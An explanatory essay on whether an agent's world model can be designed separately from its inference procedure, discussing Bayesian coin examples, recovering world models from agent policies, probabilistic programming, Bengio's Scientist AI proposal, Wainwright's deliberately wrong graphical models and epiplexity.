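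On the behavioural reading, the coin network has a uniform prior, but it may not store a distribution over biases anywhere. Whether it does matters when circumstances change. Suppose someone announces that every coin now favours heads, with all biases from 1/2 to 1 equally likely. An agent with an explicit prior can replace it and recalculate, so its probability of heads before the first toss rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The network will keep giving 1/2 unless it is trained further or its original training included such announcements.

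The network also predicts only the next toss. After three heads, the posterior probability that the coin's bias is above 0.7 is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. The network doesn't output this probability, but someone could estimate it by simulating many runs of a thousand tosses, drawing each toss from the network's prediction and adding it to the input. In about 76 per cent of these runs, more than 70 per cent of the tosses would be heads, as long as the network stayed accurate over that length. So the probability can be recovered from the network's predictions, but doing so takes further inference.

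Unlike a lookup table, the network still has to do some inference after training. Block's programmers had to think of every reply, whereas the sampler picks a hypothesis and generates data from it, so the answer to each training example is already known. Training searches for weights that turn data into good predictions, without working out a posterior for each example, and the network then has to apply those weights to data tables that nobody has seen before.

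The inference therefore takes place in two stages. Training finds a procedure, and the network carries it out when the data arrive. For a coin, the procedure is little more than counting, so someone who sees only the second stage may underestimate how much work the answer required. People similarly seem to learn from practice how much weight to give to priors and evidence.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

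If a network's predictions can contain answers to questions that nobody trained it on, the same may be true of an agent's actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model because "the world is its own best model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals has a world model that others can recover from its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. They assume the following:

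- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see the current one.
- The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and doesn't change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- It accepts goals with up to n steps, including choices between two such goals. For each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

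The world model consists of the probabilities P that each action in each state will lead to each next state. For n greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate of every such probability with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door 30 per cent of the time. A researcher asks it to pull the lever 100 times and lets it choose between two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot should aim for "more than 10" if r is 10 and "at most 60" if r is 60, and its actions show which goal it has chosen. As the researcher raises r, an ideal robot switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 30, so the researcher can infer that the lever works about 30 per cent of the time. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

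If the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the theorem guarantees an estimate for the lever within about 7 percentage points. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, the estimate is within 0.7 points, or about 2 points if the agent achieves only 10 per cent of the best possible rate. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the guarantee for the 90 per cent agent at 101 steps allows an error of nearly 5 in 1,000, so the agent may know almost nothing about the event.

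Agents that care only about the next state don't need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy that reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. The models were still quite accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

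Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, so what their theorem recovers from its behaviour is approximately true. Savage's approach, by contrast, finds beliefs that would make an agent's choices rational even if those beliefs are false. The theorem only covers agents that can see the whole state of the environment, and Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to know about things it can't see.

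None of this shows that the agent consults a model when it acts. Richens and colleagues say they prove the model's existence, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, but someone who has written it down needn't know them. Recovering the world model is far easier than factoring a large number, since the researchers give an algorithm for it, but an observer, not the agent, runs that algorithm. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the observer would have to estimate 2,000 probabilities. At 50 questions for each, the observer would ask the agent 100,000 questions, which it may never have considered on its own.

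A lookup table with the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem perfectly. An observer could work out the lever's 30 per cent from the table, although no entry contains that figure and nothing in the table uses it to choose an action. To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. For example, they can change the part that seems to represent the state of the world and see whether the agent's actions change to match.

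The difference matters when the world changes. Suppose someone oils the lever and the door now opens 60 per cent of the time. An agent that plans with a stored probability has to change one number and plan again. The lookup table needs a new entry wherever the best action has changed, and someone has to work out each one.

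## Whether the world model and the inference procedure can be designed separately

An agent that plans with a stored probability can adapt easily to an oiled lever because it keeps its description of the door separate from its way of planning. Designers would like to build whole systems this way, with one part that describes the world and another that reasons from the description, so that they could improve either part without changing the other.

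If an agent does best with the same world model whichever inference procedure it uses, a designer can look for that model without knowing anything about the procedure. Otherwise, the designer has to choose the two together. With exact inference, no model predicts better on average than the true one.

### Writing a model and leaving the inference to the computer

Probabilistic programming is the most direct attempt at separation. The user writes a sampler and states what they observed, and the language applies a general inference algorithm:

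```
Draw a bias uniformly from 0 to 1.
Toss a coin with this bias three times.
Observe: heads, heads, heads.
Report the bias.
```

One such algorithm, the Metropolis algorithm, dates from the 1950s. It starts from some bias, proposes another nearby, and divides the new bias's prior times likelihood by the old one's. If the ratio is at least 1, it moves to the new bias. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. A proposal to go from 0.5 to 0.6 has a ratio of 0.6³/0.5³, or about 1.73, so the algorithm accepts it. It accepts the reverse move 58 per cent of the time. In the long run, the fraction of its steps spent in any range of biases matches that range's posterior probability. The algorithm doesn't need to compute P(E), which would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of every ratio and so cancels.

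The algorithm needs only two numbers from the model at a time, so it works with any model that can supply them. A user can change the prior by rewriting only the first line.

The algorithm doesn't run well on every model, though. In the game with two hidden primes, every wrong pair has a likelihood of 0, so the ratios don't indicate whether the algorithm is getting closer to 83 and 97. It can only guess until it hits the right pair, which in practice would never happen with thousand-bit primes. Users of the language don't have to write an inference algorithm, but they still have to write a model that the algorithm can handle.

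### A small model and a large inference machine

Bengio and Hu argue in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that the world model and the inference machine should even differ in size. A world model should contain no more than it needs to explain the data, because a larger one can fit accidents in the data and then generalise badly. For Go, the world model needs only the few rules of the game. The inference machine, which turns those rules into good moves, should be a very large neural network, because exact inference would have to go through an astronomical number of games and a larger network can approximate exact inference more closely.

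The world model and the inference machine also learn from different material. The supply of real data limits how much the world model can learn. The inference machine can train on questions put to the world model, and only computing power limits the number of questions. For example, a program that contains the rules of Go can keep generating new games to train on, so even a huge inference machine needn't overfit.

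Bengio and Hu's method for training such a machine is the generative flow network. It builds an answer in steps, for example a molecule atom by atom, and training makes each finished answer appear with a probability proportional to its score under the world model. If the only three possible answers scored 6, 3 and 1, the network should produce them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. As with the Metropolis algorithm, the world model only has to score individual answers, and there is no need to add up the scores of all possible answers.

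In large language models, by contrast, the world model and the inference machine are "one and the same". Bengio and Hu think this explains much of the models' unreliability, since a network large enough to infer well can easily encode an overcomplicated picture of the world. They doubted that further scaling would solve the problem. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, so a single network can evidently do difficult inference. This progress is weaker evidence about whether such a network is reliable on ordinary questions, and no evidence about whether a system that separates the two would have done better.

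Go also suits their argument because people had already written down the rules. Bengio and Hu want future systems to learn the world model and the inference machine together, which makes each depend on the other. To learn a model with hidden causes, a system has to infer the causes of each observation using the inference machine it has at the time, so mistakes in the inference become mistakes in the model. In its post, the CyberCat Institute expects the guarantee of reaching the correct posterior to fail in this situation.

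### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) separated the world model from the inference procedure as part of a plan for safer AI. Their proposed Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. They claim that the system would become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because the training objective has a single best solution and more computation makes training more likely to come close to it.

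Even when an objective has a single best solution, training may not find it. Nobody knows how to make training find the solution for factoring large numbers, for example. So the claim depends on how training behaves as well as on what the objective rewards.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalise the plan in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their hypotheses are causal models, programs that specify how true-or-false statements in ordinary language depend on one another and on chance. The prior gives every causal model some probability, and they suggest favouring those with short descriptions. The data are a fixed set of observations that record most text as "someone claimed X", not as "X". Conditioning the prior on these data gives the posterior P, which a trained predictor Q estimates.

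They make these assumptions about the prior and the training:

- At least one causal model covered by the prior is correct.
- Training minimises an objective that is zero if Q agrees with P on every question and positive otherwise.
- Nothing in the training rewards Q for the effects its answers would have on the world.
- As training continues, Q comes within an ever smaller margin of P on all but a vanishing share of the questions that users ask.

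They prove from the last assumption that overconfident answers become rare. An answer counts as overconfident here if Q gives a statement a probability above 95 per cent and P gives it one below 90 per cent. Q and P then differ by more than 5 percentage points, so if the margin in the assumption is below 5 points, every overconfident answer belongs to the vanishing share of answers on which the difference exceeds that margin. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumption is already close to the conclusion. The assumption also allows serious overconfidence on questions that users seldom ask.

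For questions about risk, they recommend allowing for the predictor's error. If the predictor Q is always within 3 percentage points of the posterior P, and Q gives an accident a probability of 5 per cent, then P gives it at most 8 per cent. But they describe P as intractable in general, and they leave to future work how large the error is for a given amount of computation. P can also be wrong if the data are poor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

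The later design also divides the world model from the inference procedure differently. The causal models define the answers that Q should give, while Q learns to answer questions about both the theories and their consequences. A second network, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help. Suppose Q directly estimates a 50 per cent probability that a bridge will close, and the Explainer suggests considering whether the river will flood. If Q estimates the probability of a flood at 70 per cent, and the probability of a closure at 90 per cent with a flood and 20 per cent without one, the indirect estimate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 per cent. The two estimates can't both match P, and the training objective penalises such inconsistencies.

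Bengio and colleagues separate the definition of the right answer from the network that approximates it. Solomonoff induction allows the same separation. But the accuracy results from Bengio and colleagues don't settle whether a designer should choose the prior without regard to the approximation, because they describe what happens as the difference between Q and P disappears.

### When slow computation points to a bad model

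Statisticians often write a model and hand it to a general algorithm. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who helped develop the probabilistic programming language Stan, sums up their experience by saying that when people have trouble computing with a model, the fault often lies in the model. He calls this the folk theorem of statistical computing.

For example, suppose a doctor wants to know how much a drug and a diet each lower blood pressure, but every patient followed both. The doctor can tell from the data that together they lower it by 10 points, give or take 0.1, but not how much each contributes. If the doctor's prior gives each effect a standard deviation of 100 points, the posterior is a ridge about 1,400 times as long as it is wide, along which one effect rises as the other falls. A Metropolis sampler has to take steps no longer than the ridge's width, or most of its proposals will land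 off the ridge and be rejected. Random steps cover a distance that grows only with the square root of their number, so the sampler needs about 1,400², or two million, steps to travel the ridge's length.

The doctor knows that no drug or diet changes blood pressure by hundreds of points, so a prior with a standard deviation of 10 describes the doctor's beliefs better. It also makes the ridge ten times shorter and cuts the number of steps a hundredfold, to about 20,000. In cases like this, slow computation is evidence that something is wrong with the prior.

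The doctor could also keep the original prior and rewrite the program in terms of the sum and difference of the two effects. The sampler could then take short steps in the sum and long ones in the difference, which would make the computation much faster without changing the probabilities. So even someone who chooses a prior purely for its truth has a reason to think about inference when deciding how to write the prior down.

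Gelman's remark is a rule of thumb and has exceptions. In the game with two primes, the model is exactly right, and no improvement to it will make large numbers easier to factor.

### Why the wrong model can predict better

Improving the doctor's model also made inference easier, but the two aims can conflict. Wainwright (2006), in *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model*, shows that an agent that will use approximate inference may predict better with a deliberately wrong model.

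A small example shows how. Ann, Ben and Cara are neighbours who will each vote for or against a proposal. Each possible result has a weight, which starts at 1 and triples for every pair of neighbours who vote the same way. If all three agree, the weight is 27. In every other case exactly one pair agrees, and the weight is 3. If Ann votes for the proposal, the probability that Ben does too is

(27 + 3) / (27 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 5/6

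A busy forecaster uses a shortcut that counts only Ben's direct links to people whose votes are already known. Given Ann's vote, the shortcut makes the odds 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. This is too low, because Cara tends to agree with both of them and so makes it likelier that they agree with each other. But the forecaster also has records of many past votes, in which Ann and Ben agreed five times out of six. Choosing the strength of the link so that the shortcut reproduces this figure gives 5 instead of 3. More records won't correct the mistake, yet the shortcut now gives the right answer:

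| Known votes | Right probability that Ben votes for | Shortcut with the true strength, 3 | Shortcut with the fitted strength, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for | 83% | 75% | 83% |
| Ann and Cara for | 90% | 90% | 96% |

In the second row the shortcut leaves nobody out. It is then exact, and the true model is better.

Wainwright studied much larger networks of this kind, called Markov random fields. The approximate inference works by passing messages, in which each variable repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of what it implies about them. This is exact if the network has no loops. The procedure has three steps:

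1. Record how often each variable takes each value, and how often each pair of neighbours takes each combination.
2. Choose the parameters with which approximate inference reproduces these frequencies.
3. When a new, noisy observation arrives, add it to the model and predict with the same approximate inference.

*Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields* (Wainwright, 2006), an earlier version of the work, proves that when the network has loops, the parameters from step 2 generally differ from the true ones however much data there is. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent and usually regard that as a serious defect.

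Wainwright explains the benefit by considering two extremes. If the new observation is pure noise, the best prediction depends only on the frequencies, and step 2 guarantees that approximate inference will return them correctly. The same inference applied to the true parameters will usually return something else. If the new observation is almost perfect, the prediction follows it, so the choice of parameters hardly matters. In between, the errors cancel only partly. Wainwright proves an upper limit on how much worse the predictions are than the ideal ones, provided that a small change in the evidence never causes a large change in the inference results.

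In the experiment, 64 variables formed a grid. Each had a hidden label that determined the distribution of a number, and the task was to recover the numbers from noisy versions of them:

observation = α × number + √(1 − α²) × noise

Two predictors used the same inference method, tree-reweighted message passing, but one had the true parameters and the other had the fitted ones. The fitted parameters gave smaller errors for every α up to about 0.40, where the noise has more than twice the weight of the number. Above that, the true parameters did slightly better.

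This comparison covers one grid and one range of link strengths. The argument about pure noise is more general because it applies whenever approximate inference gives wrong frequencies for the true model. It implies that the wrong model will have an advantage if the observations are noisy enough, but it doesn't establish how far that advantage extends.

Using the same approximation for fitting and prediction does not guarantee accurate predictions. Wainwright also tried ordinary belief propagation, an older message-passing method, for both steps. When the links were weak, it did slightly better than the tree-reweighted method, and both came within 1 per cent of the smallest possible error. When the links were strong, belief propagation's error was sometimes 50 per cent above the minimum, and it could do worse than a model that ignored the links. In similar networks, this kind of breakdown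 coincided with the messages becoming able to settle on several different results. The tree-reweighted method always has a single result and remained stable.

A model fitted in this way has problems that don't show up in its predictions until conditions change. If the busy forecaster bought a faster computer and switched to exact inference, the fitted strength of 5 would give Ben a probability of 93 per cent instead of 83. If Cara moved away, Ann and Ben would agree 75 per cent of the time, as the true strength implies, but the forecaster would still predict 83 per cent. The fitted number combines a fact about Ann and Ben with a correction for ignoring Cara, and the model doesn't show how much each contributes.

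### Epiplexity

Trained networks mix facts and corrections on a much larger scale. A language model uses the same weights to recall that Paris is in France and to work through a proof, and nobody can cleanly divide those weights into a store of knowledge and a reasoning procedure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this: a learner with limited computation may need to learn things that played no part in producing its data.

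Their definition begins with a choice between programs:

```
Among all programs P that can generate samples and calculate probabilities
within time T, choose the one that minimises

length of P in bits + average of log2(1 / P(X))
```

X is the whole dataset. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program, and it is smaller if the program predicts the data well. For the chosen program, the first term is the data's epiplexity and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity therefore measures the structure that a learner with time T can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that learner.

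Suppose only three programs are available for some dataset:

| Program | Running time | Length in bits | Bits to write down the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as random | 1 second | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 |
| Knows many common patterns | 1 minute | 600 | 7,000 | 7,600 |
| Simulates the source exactly | 1 year | 300 | 2,000 | 2,300 |

For a learner with one second, the epiplexity is 50 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 10,000. For a learner with a minute, they are 600 and 7,000. For a learner with a year, they are 300 and 2,000. The learner with a minute needs the longest program because it uses a collection of patterns instead of a short rule that it doesn't have time to run.

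A pseudorandom generator is an extreme case. It might stretch a random seed of 256 bits into a million bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. An ideal observer would find only 256 bits of randomness in the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer, the output has time-bounded entropy close to a million bits and almost no epiplexity, which means the observer has almost nothing to learn from it.

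They also examine calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large primes. For an ideal observer, the total information is the same whether the primes or the product come first. They prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, data from certain one-way functions have higher total time-bounded entropy when the output comes before the input, assuming such functions exist. They also show that no polynomial-time model that fits the easy direction of a one-way function can satisfy Bayes' theorem. Such a learner has to learn separately whatever it can predict in the hard direction, because it can't get those predictions by applying Bayes' rule to what it knows about the easy one.

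#### Learning more than the source contains

For example, a detective novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent clues, without having to solve the case, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer before the reveal has to work it out from the clues.

Finzi and colleagues built an experiment on this pattern using a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They started with 32 random cells, ran the rule for four steps, and hid some of the starting cells. A transformer had to predict the final row from the remaining starting cells. The program that produced the data only had to apply the rule and delete a few cells, but the network had to work out what the missing cells might have been.

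The network learned to predict as well as possible, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. We would expect this if the network tried every combination and eliminated those that didn't fit, since 5 hidden cells have 32 combinations and 10 have 1,024. The measured epiplexity also rose when a few cells were hidden.

A second experiment, which needed no exhaustive search, used sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol's probability depended only on the symbol before it. The network was given some of these probabilities and had to estimate the rest from the sequence as it went along. Epiplexity was highest when the network received some but not all of the probabilities, because it then had to learn both how to use the ones it had and how to estimate the others, even though the program that generated the sequences did no estimation.

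Limited computation can also change what a model represents. In another cellular automaton, moving patterns form and collide. A learner without enough time to run the rule step by step can do better by recognising the patterns and learning how they behave, although the rule is defined only for single cells. When Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state many steps ahead, the measured epiplexity rose with computing power until a network that wrote out the intermediate states became the better choice, and then it fell abruptly. They think this network had learned the short rule and was running it.

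They suspect, but haven't proved, that there is no general limit on how much longer a bounded learner's best program can be than the program that produced the data, even if the learner has more time than the producer had. They can't find the shortest program for a real dataset, so they estimate its length from how quickly a neural network's errors fall during training. A much shorter program might exist that no such network would find, so the experiments are better evidence about what networks learn than about what every bounded learner needs.

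#### Are the values of chess pieces part of the model?

Finzi and colleagues also consider AlphaZero, which started from the short rules of chess and ended up with megabytes of learned weights that reflect, among other things, the relative values of the pieces. Human players constantly rely on the fact that a rook is usually worth more than a bishop, but an ideal agent has no use for it because it can work out every consequence of the rules directly.

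Bengio and Hu's scheme puts this fact in the inference machine because it follows from the rules, though a player might call it knowledge about chess. The choice matters little as long as somebody can write down the rules and keep them fixed. But nobody has a complete set of rules for weather or the economy that a computer could run. The rules that forecasters use for storms and recessions are already summaries, chosen partly because people can calculate with them, so the world model in these subjects is a product of limited computation from the start.

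Training in inference can also improve what a network knows. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which follows from them mechanically. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to work backwards to the moves. The second format had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, networks first trained on this format were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and significantly better at judging which side was ahead. Practising the harder inference seems to have taught them more about chess positions. A designer who finished the world model before starting on the inference machine would miss this benefit.

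### When separation works

How much a designer can lose by designing the world model and the inference procedure separately depends on how accurate the inference is. If inference on the true model always gives probabilities within δ of the right ones, no other model can improve any answer by more than δ. When inference is exact, δ is zero and the designer can simply look for the truest model. This is the case for chains of variables and other networks of low treewidth, as long as the true model is one of them. The two can also be designed separately in practice if δ is too small to affect any decision. In the voting example, δ was about 8 percentage points when only Ann's vote was known, and the fitted model removed all of that error.

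The relevant δ is the error on the questions the agent will face. The forecaster's shortcut is exact once all the other votes are in, so someone who predicts only at that stage should use the true strength, while someone who predicts early should use the fitted strength.

The model and the inference procedure can also be designed separately when inference is very poor, provided the agent can check its answers against the model. A factoring program can use guesses, heuristics or an unreliable neural network, because a single multiplication exposes any mistake. Giving the program a false rule for multiplication would not improve it. The agent has no such check when it needs a probability that depends on a sum over many cases. For example, it cannot tell from the estimates alone whether 75 or 83 per cent is the better figure for Ben's vote.

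The case for joint design is strongest when the approximation makes large, regular errors, the questions stay much the same, and the agent can't check its answers. It is also strong when the true model would take too long to run, as with the learner that needed moving patterns instead of single cells. If the world or the hardware is likely to change, a designer might accept worse predictions now in exchange for a model that will remain correct. The forecaster can partly avoid this choice by keeping the voting records as well as the fitted strength, and refitting the model whenever the inference method improves.
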